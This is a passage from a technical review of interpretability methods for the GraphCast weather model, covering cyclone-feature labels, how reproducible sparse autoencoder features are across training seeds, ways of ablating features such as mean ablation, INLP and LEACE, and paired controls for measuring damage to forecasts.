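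The untrained copy of GraphCast is the best available control for checking such labels, but MacMillan and Ouellette compared the 20 most active features of each network only by eye. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows why that is unreliable. They trained autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights, had another language model describe the features, and scored how well each description predicted where its feature was active. In many settings, descriptions of the random networks' features scored about as well as those of the trained networks' features. The random networks' features did tend to be simpler, often responding to a single word, much as the untrained GraphCast's features mostly marked regions of the globe.

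The autoencoder also needs a control. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language-model states while keeping important parts at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's output, compared with 0.72. A similar test for GraphCast would fit the same 4,096 cyclone probes to an autoencoder with fixed random directions, and again to one trained on an untrained copy of GraphCast. If either produced a feature with an F1 near 0.48, that score would be weak evidence about what GraphCast learned. It seems more likely that the F1 would drop sharply, but nobody has reported the numbers.

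### The same storms in five dictionaries

Liu and colleagues tested whether a cyclone feature is a stable finding or an accident of one training run. They used MacMillan and Ouellette's settings but trained five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers, each from a different random starting point. They compared the resulting 80 dictionaries with 205 cyclones at 2,115 times in 2018 and 2019. For position, they scored the overlap between $A_k$, the nodes where feature $k$ is active, and $M$, the nodes inside the cyclones' areas of strong wind:

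$$F_{1,k} = \frac{2\,|A_k \cap M|}{|A_k| + |M|}$$

They then took the median over time. In their main layer-8 dictionary, feature 613 scored 0.512. That is close to feature 3243's 0.48, but the agreement is only rough because the labels, years and scoring rules differ. Feature numbers don't correspond across dictionaries. Feature 1710 follows Arctic ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary but is one of the four best cyclone features in this one.

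All five layer-8 dictionaries had a feature that followed cyclones. The leading feature's F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. The main dictionary had the highest value for both. A researcher who trained only that dictionary would find one obvious cyclone feature, but with another starting point, two features were almost tied. Removing the leading cyclone feature would therefore be a different experiment in each dictionary.

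To measure how widely an attribute is spread, Liu and colleagues turned the scores into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and computed an effective number of features:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This measure equals $n$ if $n$ features have equal shares. The four best position features in the main dictionary scored 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154, which gives 3.1. Over the whole dictionary, it was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pattern of pressure around the storm, and 703 for intensity. Position and pressure pattern shared the equivalent of about four features.

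The rise from 3.1 to 18.5 comes from thousands of features that each overlap slightly with cyclones, so it doesn't mean that GraphCast has 18 cyclone features. The figure of 703 for intensity is even weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues scaled each feature's activation and each storm's pressure anomaly to run from 0 to 1, then measured how far apart they typically were. A feature that stayed at zero would typically be off by 0.252. One that hovered around a quarter of its maximum in every storm, weak or strong, could beat that without tracking intensity. The measure therefore can't show that hundreds of features encode storm intensity.

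In the first days of Hurricane Dorian, in 2019, feature 613 was weak and covered only part of the storm. Its overlap reached 0.846 on 1 September, near the hurricane's peak, and the feature faded before the storm did. Ablating such a feature in a forecast that starts with a young storm would change little at first, because there is little to remove. Even if the ablation had no effect over the first day or two, the forecast could still depend on the feature later.

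In deeper layers, the chosen feature matches the storm's position six hours ahead better than its present position. Liu and colleagues chose each layer's feature for its match with the present position, which biased the comparison towards the present, so this finding is stronger than it may look. They found no similar shift for intensity. They note that all these matches show only that the features correspond to properties of the storm, not that the forecast depends on them.

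### Testing a label by rotating the map

Gu and Last wanted to find features linked to the processes that drive cyclones, such as rising air, but had no hand-drawn maps of those processes. They used MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder. For each feature $f$ and weather field $m$, they calculated $A_{f,m}$, the field's average departure from its mean, in standard deviations, at the nodes and times where the feature is active. They took the field with the largest $|A_{f,m}|$ as the feature's candidate label.

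This method gives every feature a candidate label, even if the feature is meaningless. For example, a feature that is active only in the tropics tends to coincide with humid air wherever in the tropics it is active. Gu and Last therefore compared each association with what chance alignment would produce. They shifted the feature's activation in longitude by 127 different amounts, keeping the weather fixed, and recalculated $A_{f,m}$ each time. Each shift keeps the size, shape and latitude of the active area but places it over the weather at other longitudes. If the true alignment gives a stronger association than nearly all the shifted ones, latitude and size can't explain it.

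Testing thousands of features at the usual 5% level would produce many false labels, about 205 for 4,096 tests. Gu and Last controlled for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all $n$ tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le 0.05\,\frac{i}{n}$$

and accepts every test up to that rank. If its assumptions hold, false discoveries should make up at most 5% of the accepted ones on average. Gu and Last also required a clear winner. The strongest association had to lead the second strongest by more than it did in 95% of the rotated cases. This removes features that go equally well with several fields, as many near a cyclone would.

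The whole procedure still labelled 2.7% of features on data with no real alignment between features and weather, which would be about 110 features in a dictionary of 4,096. Whether this is acceptable depends on what share of features get labels on the real data, which Gu and Last don't report. If 1,000 features did, perhaps one label in nine would be spurious, but if only 300 did, it could be more than one in three.

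It is also a little surprising that the figure isn't closer to zero, since false-discovery control should usually accept nothing when there is nothing to find. The small number of rotations may be the reason. A feature that beats all 127 rotations gets a p-value of 1/128 if the researcher counts the true alignment among the possibilities, as is usual. Otherwise it gets 0, which passes automatically. With 1/128, the rule accepts either nothing or at least about 16% of all tests, because $0.05\,i/n$ reaches 1/128 only when $i/n$ is about 0.16. Anyone repeating the calibration should state which convention they use and report the null rate alongside the real one.

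Rotation doesn't rule out some other explanations. A feature that marks only the Amazon would pass as a humidity feature, because the Amazon is more humid than most places at its latitude. Holding out regions, as for a probe, would help detect this. The calibrated labels also came from only four fields (low-level vorticity, humidity, rising air and wind shear), so a feature that represents something else can at best be named after whichever of the four it most resembles. A name can also imply more than was measured. Gu and Last call feature 2401 a convection feature, but the corresponding field in their calibration is rising air, which also occurs along fronts and over mountains. They state that their labels are statistical associations and don't establish that a feature represents the process it is named after.

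Gu and Last used a related test to identify grid-locked features, which are tied to GraphCast's mesh rather than to the weather. They rotated the input, ran the model again, and compared each feature's new activation with its old one, both at the same mesh nodes and at the rotated positions. They counted a feature as grid-locked if the correlation at the same nodes was higher by at least 0.5 at each of five rotations, from 45 to 270 degrees. Six features met this standard, including the one whose removal harms the global forecast.

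### One fit's slice of a shared subspace

Another training run may find only some of the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. They paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a small language model, Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. In the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary four times the size, they shared 30%. Many of the unshared features had sensible descriptions.

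GraphCast's autoencoder may be more reproducible than that, because Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries with fewer active features. But the features that researchers most want to ablate are among the least reproducible. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none, and the unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. This is a concern for a cyclone feature, which is necessarily active at few nodes. Stability also distinguished GPT-2 from a copy with random weights, whose features rarely reappeared even though their descriptions could score well.

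More training data helps, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million examples. Training on 5 million examples came close to the reference's reconstruction quality, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million examples, 29% did. The features may therefore still be changing after reconstruction error levels off, as it did for MacMillan and Ouellette after 20 years of weather data. GraphCast's 2.39 billion examples are also less varied than the same number of independent examples would be, because neighbouring nodes and successive times are so alike.

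Unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features nearly as well as the other run's own main directions did. The runs had divided the same region of the space into different features. An artificial example showed how this can happen. Of 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

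This is likely to affect properties that need more than one dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of the months of the year, which lie on a ring in the language model Mistral-7B and which an ordinary autoencoder splits among a dozen main features. Suppose a property lies on a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder can use only one active feature to represent it. With $N$ evenly spaced directions, the worst error is $\sin(\pi/N)$. Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 features, and keeping it below 0.05 takes 63, each covering a small arc. With two features active at a time, four directions could describe the circle exactly, but this would take up two of the node's 32 slots for active features. Time of day and wind direction are both circular, so some of GraphCast's many daily features may be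 arcs of one ring.

The effect of ablating a single feature therefore depends on which directions the autoencoder learned. Suppose that GraphCast stores a storm's strength in a plane, that a certain storm has the state $(1, 0)$, and that the later layers use only the first number. If one autoencoder learns the direction $(1, 0)$, subtracting that feature leaves $(0, 0)$, and the forecast loses the storm's strength. Another autoencoder learns $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, and the storm activates each by 0.71. Subtracting the first of these leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$. The number that the later layers use falls only by half, so the damage is half as large, although the network and the storm are the same. If more features share the plane, removing any one of them might do hardly more damage than removing a matched control.

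A small effect from one feature is therefore weak evidence that the forecast doesn't need the property, and a large effect measures the importance of that feature's direction, not of everything GraphCast represents about the property. The choice of autoencoder matters in the same way as the random start. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) reports that SONNY, a small weather transformer, had 975 features in use with one kind of encoder and 566 with another.

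A better experiment would choose features by the same rule in several dictionaries, remove each dictionary's leading group together, and compare the damage. In the example, removing all the features in the plane gives the same result with either autoencoder. The control must also remove as many directions as the group does, because removing four does more harm than removing one, whatever they represent. Feature 3243 and the features that Gu and Last labelled all come from a single autoencoder. Liu and colleagues have published their autoencoders, so other researchers could repeat the ablations on five layer-8 dictionaries without training anything. They could also check directly whether the five leading cyclone features point in the same direction, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

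## Ways of removing a feature and what to put in its place

GraphCast's layers need 512 numbers at every mesh node, so an experimenter can remove a feature only by overwriting it with another value. The choice of value can change the measured damage severalfold. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information about the day's weather that the later layers would have used. Spoofing gives those layers misleading information, because the new value resembles some other weather or contradicts the rest of the hidden state in a way that never occurred in training. Only harm from deletion is evidence of whether the forecast uses the feature.

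### Zeros, averages and values from other dates

The simplest method sets the feature's value $f$ to zero. But zero doesn't necessarily mean the feature is absent, because it has no special meaning for a network's activations, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, zero is four standard deviations below the mean. If the channel's values follow a bell curve, only about one in 30,000 is that low. The later layers have almost never received such a value, so the forecast may go badly wrong even if the channel's normal variation doesn't affect it.

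There are two common alternatives. Mean ablation sets $f' = \mathbb{E}[f]$, the feature's average. Resampling sets $f'(t) = f(t')$, the feature's value on another date $t'$. Suppose that the forecast simply equals the channel's value. The mean squared change in the forecast is then

| Replacement | Formula | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ | 4.25 |
| The mean | $\sigma^2$ | 0.25 |
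| A random other date | $2\sigma^2$ | 0.50 |

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. No constant does less damage than 0.25, so that is the cost of losing the information. The other 4.00 that comes from zeroing is spoofing. Resampling costs twice as much as the mean because the substitute brings in weather of its own.

In a real network, the later layers are not linear, and the least harmful constant need not be the mean. Optimal ablation searches for it:

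$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(g_a(X),\ g(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $g(X)$ is the intact network's output, $g_a(X)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as the mean, and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore spoofing. The same search in GraphCast would need gradients through the later layers, and also through every later step to find the best constant for a five-day forecast. It is probably worth doing when mean ablation does a lot of damage and the conclusion depends on how much.

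Zeroing is reasonable for most features of a sparse autoencoder, because TopK already sets them to zero at nearly all nodes. But grid-locked features are active at the same nodes whatever the weather, so a zero there is abnormal. Gu and Last set these features to zero throughout a 48-hour rollout, so some of the damage they measured could be spoofing. Replacing the activation at each node with that node's average would help settle this. If the damage disappeared, the network would need the feature as a fixed offset at those nodes, not as information about the weather.

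Replacing a feature with its mean works well when its values cluster around the mean. It works badly for a feature that is 4 by day and 0 at night, because the average of 2 may never occur. Resampling, which takes the value from another date, always supplies a value that has occurred, though perhaps not in combination with the rest of the hidden state on the day being tested. The experimenter should take the values for all nodes from the same substitute date, because drawing a separate date for each node would produce a pattern unlike any real atmosphere. Repeating the test with several substitute dates and averaging the results reduces the influence of any one date's weather.

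Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give some evidence for using realistic values. They corrupted sentences by adding random noise to key words or swapping in other real words, then restored one part of the network at a time to see which parts repaired the answer. In a test of factual recall, the largest effect was two to five times as high with noise as with real words. In another test, noise made one attention head look harmful, though earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states unlike those in training, but they call their evidence for this tentative.

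### A baseline for the place, the season and the hour

When an experimenter takes the replacement value from another date, the test covers everything that differs between the two dates. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" tests where the network handles the landmark, while using the Italian version of the prompt tests where it handles the language.

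Suppose a researcher removes a hurricane over the Gulf of Mexico on an August afternoon by substituting values from a January night. The swap removes the storm, but it also changes the season and the hour. If the forecast gets worse, the researcher can't tell which change was responsible. This problem is common because many of GraphCast's features vary in cycles. MacMillan and Ouellette found one feature that is active over deserts in the early morning and another that is active over rain forests by day. Using a global average as the replacement would mix deserts with oceans and noon with midnight.

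A better baseline is the feature's average at the same node $i$, in the same month $m$ and at the same hour $\tau$:

$$f' = \bar f(i, m, \tau)$$

With four times of day, this takes about two million averages per feature, and each average uses roughly 1,200 values from 40 years of data. To remove a storm, the researcher should also leave dates with a storm nearby out of the averages.

By design, the matched baseline still varies with location, month and hour, so it keeps some of the feature's information. For example, replacing the feature that follows Arctic sea ice with its average for the month removes only the differences between years, so the forecast could still depend on the feature's seasonal cycle. Testing whether it does requires replacing the feature with each node's average over the whole year, even though that value will be unusual in some months.

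Gu and Last use a baseline of this kind for storms. Their operator changes only the part of a feature's activation that exceeds its normal level:

$$f' = f + (a - 1)\max(f - f_{\text{normal}},\ 0)$$

Here $f_{\text{normal}}$ is the typical activation on storm-free dates at the same place and time of year, and $a$ multiplies any excess above it. If $f = 3$ and $f_{\text{normal}} = 1$, the excess is 2. Setting $a = 0$ removes the excess and leaves 1, $a = 1$ changes nothing, and $a = 2$ doubles the excess and gives 5. A node whose activation is below normal stays as it is.

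To find storm-free dates, Gu and Last excluded those on which MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone feature was substantially active. If the target feature was inactive on all the remaining dates, they set $f_{\text{normal}}$ to 0, so removing the feature means zeroing it. Convection has a daily cycle, especially over land, so matching the hour as well would be safer for a convection feature.

An experimenter can also reverse the swap by putting values from a stormy date into a quiet one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this tests whether the inserted values are sufficient to produce the behaviour, while removal tests whether they are necessary.

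### Projecting out a direction

When the target is a direction rather than a single number, the usual method is projection. For a direction $w$ of length one,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

This sets the state's component along $w$ to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $w$ unchanged. It has the same weakness as zeroing. GraphCast's hidden states drift away from the origin, so the average component along $w$ may be far from zero. Subtracting only the departure from an average state $\mu$ avoids this:

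$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot w\big)\,w$$

The average can be matched for place, season and hour, as before. Replacing $\mu$ with the state from a single other date gives the swap that Liao and Cao made in their pendulum network.

Projection suits a claim about one particular direction, but it doesn't remove everything a linear readout could find. After the researcher projects out one probe's direction, a new probe can often recover the property from what is left. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step until no linear classifier does better than guessing. This is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that Elazar and colleagues used in their amnesic-probing experiments on BERT. For a yes-or-no property, $m$ rounds give

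$$h' = (I - w_m w_m^{\top}) \cdots (I - w_1 w_1^{\top})\,h$$

where each $w_k$ is the unit direction found in round $k$. For a numerical quantity, a regression takes the place of the classifier.

INLP assumes that every direction it finds encodes only the target property. Kumar and colleagues proved that when the property correlates with something the network relies on, the first round can do damage that later rounds can't repair.

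*Mean projection* removes a feature with a single projection, using the difference between the average state with the property and the average state without it as the direction to remove. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection made gender in word vectors about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as INLP did, and disturbed the rest of the space less. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it is quick, but warn that outliers can shift the averages. This could matter for cyclones, which cover so few nodes that a handful of huge storms might determine the direction.

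### Erasing everything a linear readout could use

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, guarantees on the data used to fit it that no linear readout can predict the property better than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when every entry of the edited state has zero covariance with the property. Many edits achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance:

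$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

The matrix $W$ rescales and mixes the channels so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. $P$ then projects onto the directions that covary with the property, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling and mixing. LEACE subtracts the result from the state.

For a single quantity $z$, the formula has a simpler form. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states and $c$ the list of covariances between each channel and $z$. Then

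$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot c}\; c, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} c$$

The vector $w$ is the direction of an ordinary least-squares probe for $z$. LEACE reads the state along $w$ but edits it along $c$, which usually points in a different direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simple projection along the difference between class averages is the special case in which the channels have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation, conditions that weather variables are far from meeting.

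The two-variable example shows how much this matters. Take the network that stores both standardized pressure and vorticity, $h = (p, v)$, with a correlation of −0.8, but forecasts from pressure alone. The probe for vorticity has the direction $w = (0, 1)$, and the covariances are $c = (-0.8,\ 1)$. LEACE gives

$$h' = (p, v) - v\,(-0.8,\ 1) = (p + 0.8v,\ 0)$$

This method subtracts from pressure everything that vorticity predicts. The remainder, $p + 0.8v$, has a variance of $1 + 0.64 - 1.28 = 0.36$, so only 36% of the variance of $p$ remains. The forecast changes by $0.8v$, which gives a mean squared error of 0.64. Simple projection still causes no error.

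| Method | State after removal | Vorticity still decodable ($R^2$) | Squared error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting out the probe's direction | $(p,\ 0)$ | 0.64 | 0 |
| LEACE | $(p + 0.8v,\ 0)$ | 0 | 0.64 |
| Projecting out the covariance direction $c$ | $(0.61p + 0.49v,\ 0.49p + 0.39v)$ | 0 | 0.69 |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\ 0)$ | 0 | 1 |

The covariance direction is the counterpart of mean projection for a continuous quantity. INLP removes the vorticity axis in its first round. In the second round, pressure still predicts vorticity, so INLP removes the pressure axis too.

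All three methods that fully hide vorticity damage a forecast that never used it. In a state with 512 dimensions, removing a random direction would usually do much less damage, so a researcher would probably conclude that the forecast depends on vorticity. Damage after LEACE is therefore weak evidence that the forecast uses the property itself, because the forecast may depend only on something correlated with it. A lack of damage after LEACE is stronger evidence against use than a lack of damage after simple projection, which may have left a second copy of the property.

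He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable for yes-or-no labels. If the property and the task are associated, any edit that hides the property from linear readouts both overall and among cases with the same task label also destroys the linear information about the task. They instead remove only the differences that remain among cases with the same task label. In the example, the same idea means hiding what vorticity adds once pressure is known. The smallest such edit replaces $v$ with $-0.8p$, the value that pressure implies, and the forecast doesn't change.

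A researcher could apply this to GraphCast by sorting nodes into pressure bands and erasing vorticity within each band. But that requires knowing in advance that pressure is the variable to hold fixed. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed a similar problem in text, where gender could be hidden across a whole set of biographies but still detectable in those of nurses. A probe for fronts could likewise fail over the whole globe but still work over Europe.

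*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes another variant, which hides the property while keeping the state's covariance with the task. It is not ideal for ablation because, in the example, it turns $p$ into $(p + 0.8v)/0.36$, which raises the squared error to 1.78. A new readout trained on the edited states could undo the scaling, but a forecaster's frozen layers can't.

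LEACE has some practical advantages over INLP. *LEACE* reports a test on 18 parts of speech in BERT, where 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. LEACE also needs only averages and covariances, which a researcher can accumulate over years of GraphCast states without storing them all.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readouts, but GraphCast's layers are nonlinear, and a nonlinear readout can still recover much of an erased property. Ravfogel and colleagues found this with INLP, which has the same limit. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier could no longer tell words with male associations from words with female ones, but a network with one hidden layer was still right 85% of the time. An edit at one layer also changes the states at every later layer. To erase a property throughout the network,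 the researcher should fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, run the next layer on the edited states, and repeat the process at each layer.

If the researcher fits LEACE on states computed from ERA5, its guarantee may fail by day five of a rollout, when the inputs are the model's own forecasts. The researcher can check for this by refitting a probe on edited states from later in the rollout.

### Editing one autoencoder feature

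An autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat v$ of a node's state $v$ is never perfect. If the experimenter removes a feature and passes on only the reconstruction, the forecast suffers from the missing feature and from the reconstruction error at the same time. MacMillan and Ouellette avoid this by adding the error back:

$$v' = \hat v_{\text{edited}} + (v - \hat v)$$

They multiply the activation $\alpha_f$ of the chosen feature by $1 + \gamma$ and leave the other features as they were. Everything else cancels, which leaves

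$$v' = v + \gamma\,\alpha_f\,d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's direction. Setting $\gamma = -1$ subtracts the feature's whole contribution, which is how *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) defines ablation. The lowest value that MacMillan and Ouellette used was −0.5, so they weakened the cyclone feature by half but never removed it.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) passes the autoencoder's reconstruction on through an image classifier without adding back the reconstruction error. This requires a separate baseline in which the autoencoder rebuilds the state with no feature removed. Adding the error back is better for a weather model, because a cyclone feature is active at very few nodes, while reconstruction error affects every edited node and could easily be larger than the effect under test.

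Subtracting a feature differs from projecting out its direction because the autoencoder's directions are not at right angles to each other. Suppose a state contains 2 units of a feature with direction $(1, 0)$ and 3 units of another with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, which add up to $(3.8, 2.4)$. Subtracting the 2 units leaves $(1.8, 2.4)$, exactly the other feature's contribution. Projecting out $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 2.4)$, which removes part of the other feature's contribution too. Projection also changes nodes where the autoencoder's feature is inactive.

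Subtraction is therefore the better choice for testing a particular autoencoder feature, but it depends on the autoencoder's estimate of how strong the feature is. If that estimate is too low, or if several features share the property, some of the property remains after subtraction. The experimenter can also replace $\alpha_f$ with a matched baseline $\alpha'_f$ instead of zero, by setting $v' = v + (\alpha'_f - \alpha_f)\,d_f$.

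### One step or all of them, the globe or a disk

In a rollout, the experimenter also has to choose when to remove the feature. If they remove it only at the first step, the second step takes in one damaged state, the first forecast, and one intact state, the observed weather at the start. GraphCast can then compute the feature again, and the damage may fade. This experiment measures what the feature contributes at that one step.

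Removing the feature at every step tests whether the model can forecast without it throughout. MacMillan and Ouellette edited all 40 steps of a ten-day forecast, and Gu and Last repeated their edit every six hours. The damage then accumulates, and the edit changes as the forecast does. If the first few removals weaken a storm, the cyclone feature will be less active at later steps, leaving less to remove. To measure the direct effect without this feedback, the researcher can give the model ERA5 states at every step and score each six-hour forecast separately.

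A matched baseline has to change with the time of day during the rollout. If a forecast starts at midnight, the network processes 6 a.m. weather at the second step and noon weather at the third, so the replacement values must come from those hours.

Where to remove the feature depends on the claim being tested. Removing a vorticity feature over the whole globe could weaken a hurricane directly or change the distant highs and lows that steer it. Removing the feature only near the storm tests the local effect. Gu and Last edit a disk with a radius of 1,500 km, which contains about 560 of GraphCast's 40,962 nodes. They report that the effect stops growing once the radius reaches 750 km, so the exact radius beyond that matters little as long as the storm stays well inside the disk.

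However, their disk stays centred on the storm's starting position, and their forecasts run for 96 hours. A storm moving steadily at 20 km/h would reach the disk's edge after 75 hours, and the edit would then miss much of it. A moving disk would solve this, but it should follow the storm's track in the intact forecast. If it followed the edited storm, different edits could move the disk to different places, and the comparison would no longer be between edits to the same regions.

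## Measuring the damage to the forecast against matched controls

GraphCast predicts 227 quantities at each of 40 lead times in a ten-day forecast, which gives 9,080 global error scores. If an experimenter compared a target feature with its control on every score at the usual 5% level, about 450 comparisons would look significant even if the target mattered no more than the control. The experimenter should therefore choose the output variable, region and lead time before running the ablation, based on what the feature is supposed to represent.

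### Choosing the measure

Lam and colleagues made this kind of choice when they evaluated GraphCast's forecasts of atmospheric rivers. They scored water vapour transport, and only over coastal North America and the eastern Pacific from October to April, when atmospheric rivers are most frequent there. Someone who removes an atmospheric-river feature could use the same measure. For a cyclone feature, the natural choice is the storm's minimum MSLP on the days it intensifies.

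The experimenter also has to decide whether to measure how much the forecast changes or how much worse it gets. Suppose the intact forecast has a z500 error of 7.9 m, and the removal shifts the forecast by a typical $e$ metres in a pattern unrelated to the existing error. The squares add, so the new error is

$$\sqrt{7.9^2 + e^2}$$

A shift of 1 m raises the error by only 0.06 m, while a shift of 5.1 m raises it by 1.5 m. An error score can therefore miss a small effect that a comparison with the intact forecast would detect. But that comparison can't show whether the change made the forecast worse. Both measures come from the same runs, so it is easy to report both.

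For storms, a useful alternative is to measure how much a removal reduces the predicted deepening, the fall in central pressure as a storm intensifies. This doesn't require knowing the true pressure, which ERA5 records poorly for the strongest storms. For the seven that Gu and Last studied, ERA5's minimum pressures were more than 40 hPa too high because its grid is too coarse. Measuring deepening also avoids a misleading result that could arise if GraphCast made a storm too strong. Removing a feature that strengthens the storm would then lower the forecast error, so the feature would seem harmful.

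It also helps to write down in advance which sign would support the hypothesis. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks trained to satisfy differential equations. They removed autoencoder features that matched physical concepts and measured how much of the domain contained 80% of the resulting change. From the value for each of these target features, they subtracted the average value for ten control features with similar mean activation. They expected a negative difference, which by their definition means that the target's effect is more concentrated than the controls'. The difference was negative for two of the six equations and averaged +0.032, so the controls' effects were slightly more concentrated on average. Their discussion nevertheless treats the positive values as a success.

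This measure would have been uninformative even with the right sign. The researchers edited the last hidden layer, and the output is a linear function of that layer. Removing feature $k$ therefore changes the output at position $x$ and time $t$ by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\; W_{\text{out}}\, d_k$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation, $d_k$ is its direction and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output layer's weights. Only $z_k$ varies over the domain, so a map of the effect is just a map of the activation multiplied by a constant. The measure would be the same whether the output depended on the feature heavily or hardly at all.

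Some ablation studies fix their choices in advance. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* set its threshold for success, two of its controls and three main comparisons before measuring anything. It also sampled the features to test before computing any output errors. Gu and Last published pre-registration documents and drew the control features for their storm experiments at random before seeing any results.

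### Pairing each removal with a control

Some start dates are harder to forecast than others, and this variation can hide a small effect. Gu and Last therefore compare the target and its control on the same dates. For start date $i$, they compute

$$d_i = \mathrm{RMSE}(\text{target removed})_i - \mathrm{RMSE}(\text{control removed})_i$$

and average over the dates. These invented errors show how much the pairing helps:

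| Start month | Control removed (m) | Target removed (m) | $d_i$ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8.9 | 9.2 | 0.3 |
| March | 8.4 | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| May | 7.6 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| July | 7.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| September | 7.5 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| November | 8.5 | 8.9 | 0.4 |

The average difference is 0.30 m, with a standard error of 0.04 m when the runs are paired by date. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would raise the standard error to 0.40 m, too large to distinguish the effect from zero. The difference is also positive on all six dates, which would happen once in 64 times if each sign were a coin toss. This reasoning requires dates far enough apart to have unrelated weather. Gu and Last used six dates about two months apart in 2020, after GraphCast's training period.

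The difference $d_i$ equals the damage from removing the target minus the damage from removing the control, so the intact forecast's error cancels out. Any harm the editing procedure does in both runs also largely cancels. For example, if an experimenter passes on the autoencoder's reconstruction without adding back its error, both forecasts get worse by about the same amount.

The experimenter should still report the two damages separately. If removing the target raises the error by 0.1 m and removing the control lowers it by 0.4 m, $d_i$ is 0.5 m, even though removing the target changed the error less.

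### Removing a feature tied to the mesh

Gu and Last first used this design on the six grid-locked features, which had stayed at the same mesh nodes in the five-rotation test. (They left out angles at which a feature's pattern repeats, because those rotations can't show whether the feature stayed in place or moved with the weather.) They set each of the six to zero throughout a 48-hour forecast. As a control, they removed a feature that was not grid-locked but covered a similar area and had similar connections in the mesh. Removing one of the grid-locked features raised the global z500 error by 1.50 m, or 19%, which implies a rise from about 7.9 m to 9.4 m. Removing a feature with similar coverage and a fixed pattern over land added almost no error. The forecast of global z500 two days ahead therefore depends on the grid-locked feature, although that feature has no evident meteorological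 meaning.

Many of the six features had smaller effects than this, especially those that covered less of the globe, and the effects varied by weather variable.

MacMillan and Ouellette, who first described grid-locked features in GraphCast, called them spurious and undesirable for interpretability. They left open whether such features also harm the forecast. Gu and Last's result shows that the trained network depends on at least one of them. A network trained on a more uniform mesh might forecast just as well without grid-locked features.

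The control matches the two features on coverage but not on strength. Autoencoder directions have length one, so zeroing a feature moves each node's hidden state by a distance equal to the feature's activation there. If the grid-locked feature usually has larger activations than the land feature, removing it moves the states further and would probably do more damage whatever the feature represents. A control that moved the states equally far would rule out this explanation.

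The rotation test might also fail to distinguish features tied to the mesh from features tied to geography. GraphCast receives longitude and the land–sea mask as inputs, along with the weather. If those inputs stay in place while the weather rotates, features that mark a location on the earth will stay in place, as will features that mark a position in the mesh. Rotating only the mesh would separate the two.

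### Weakening seven storms

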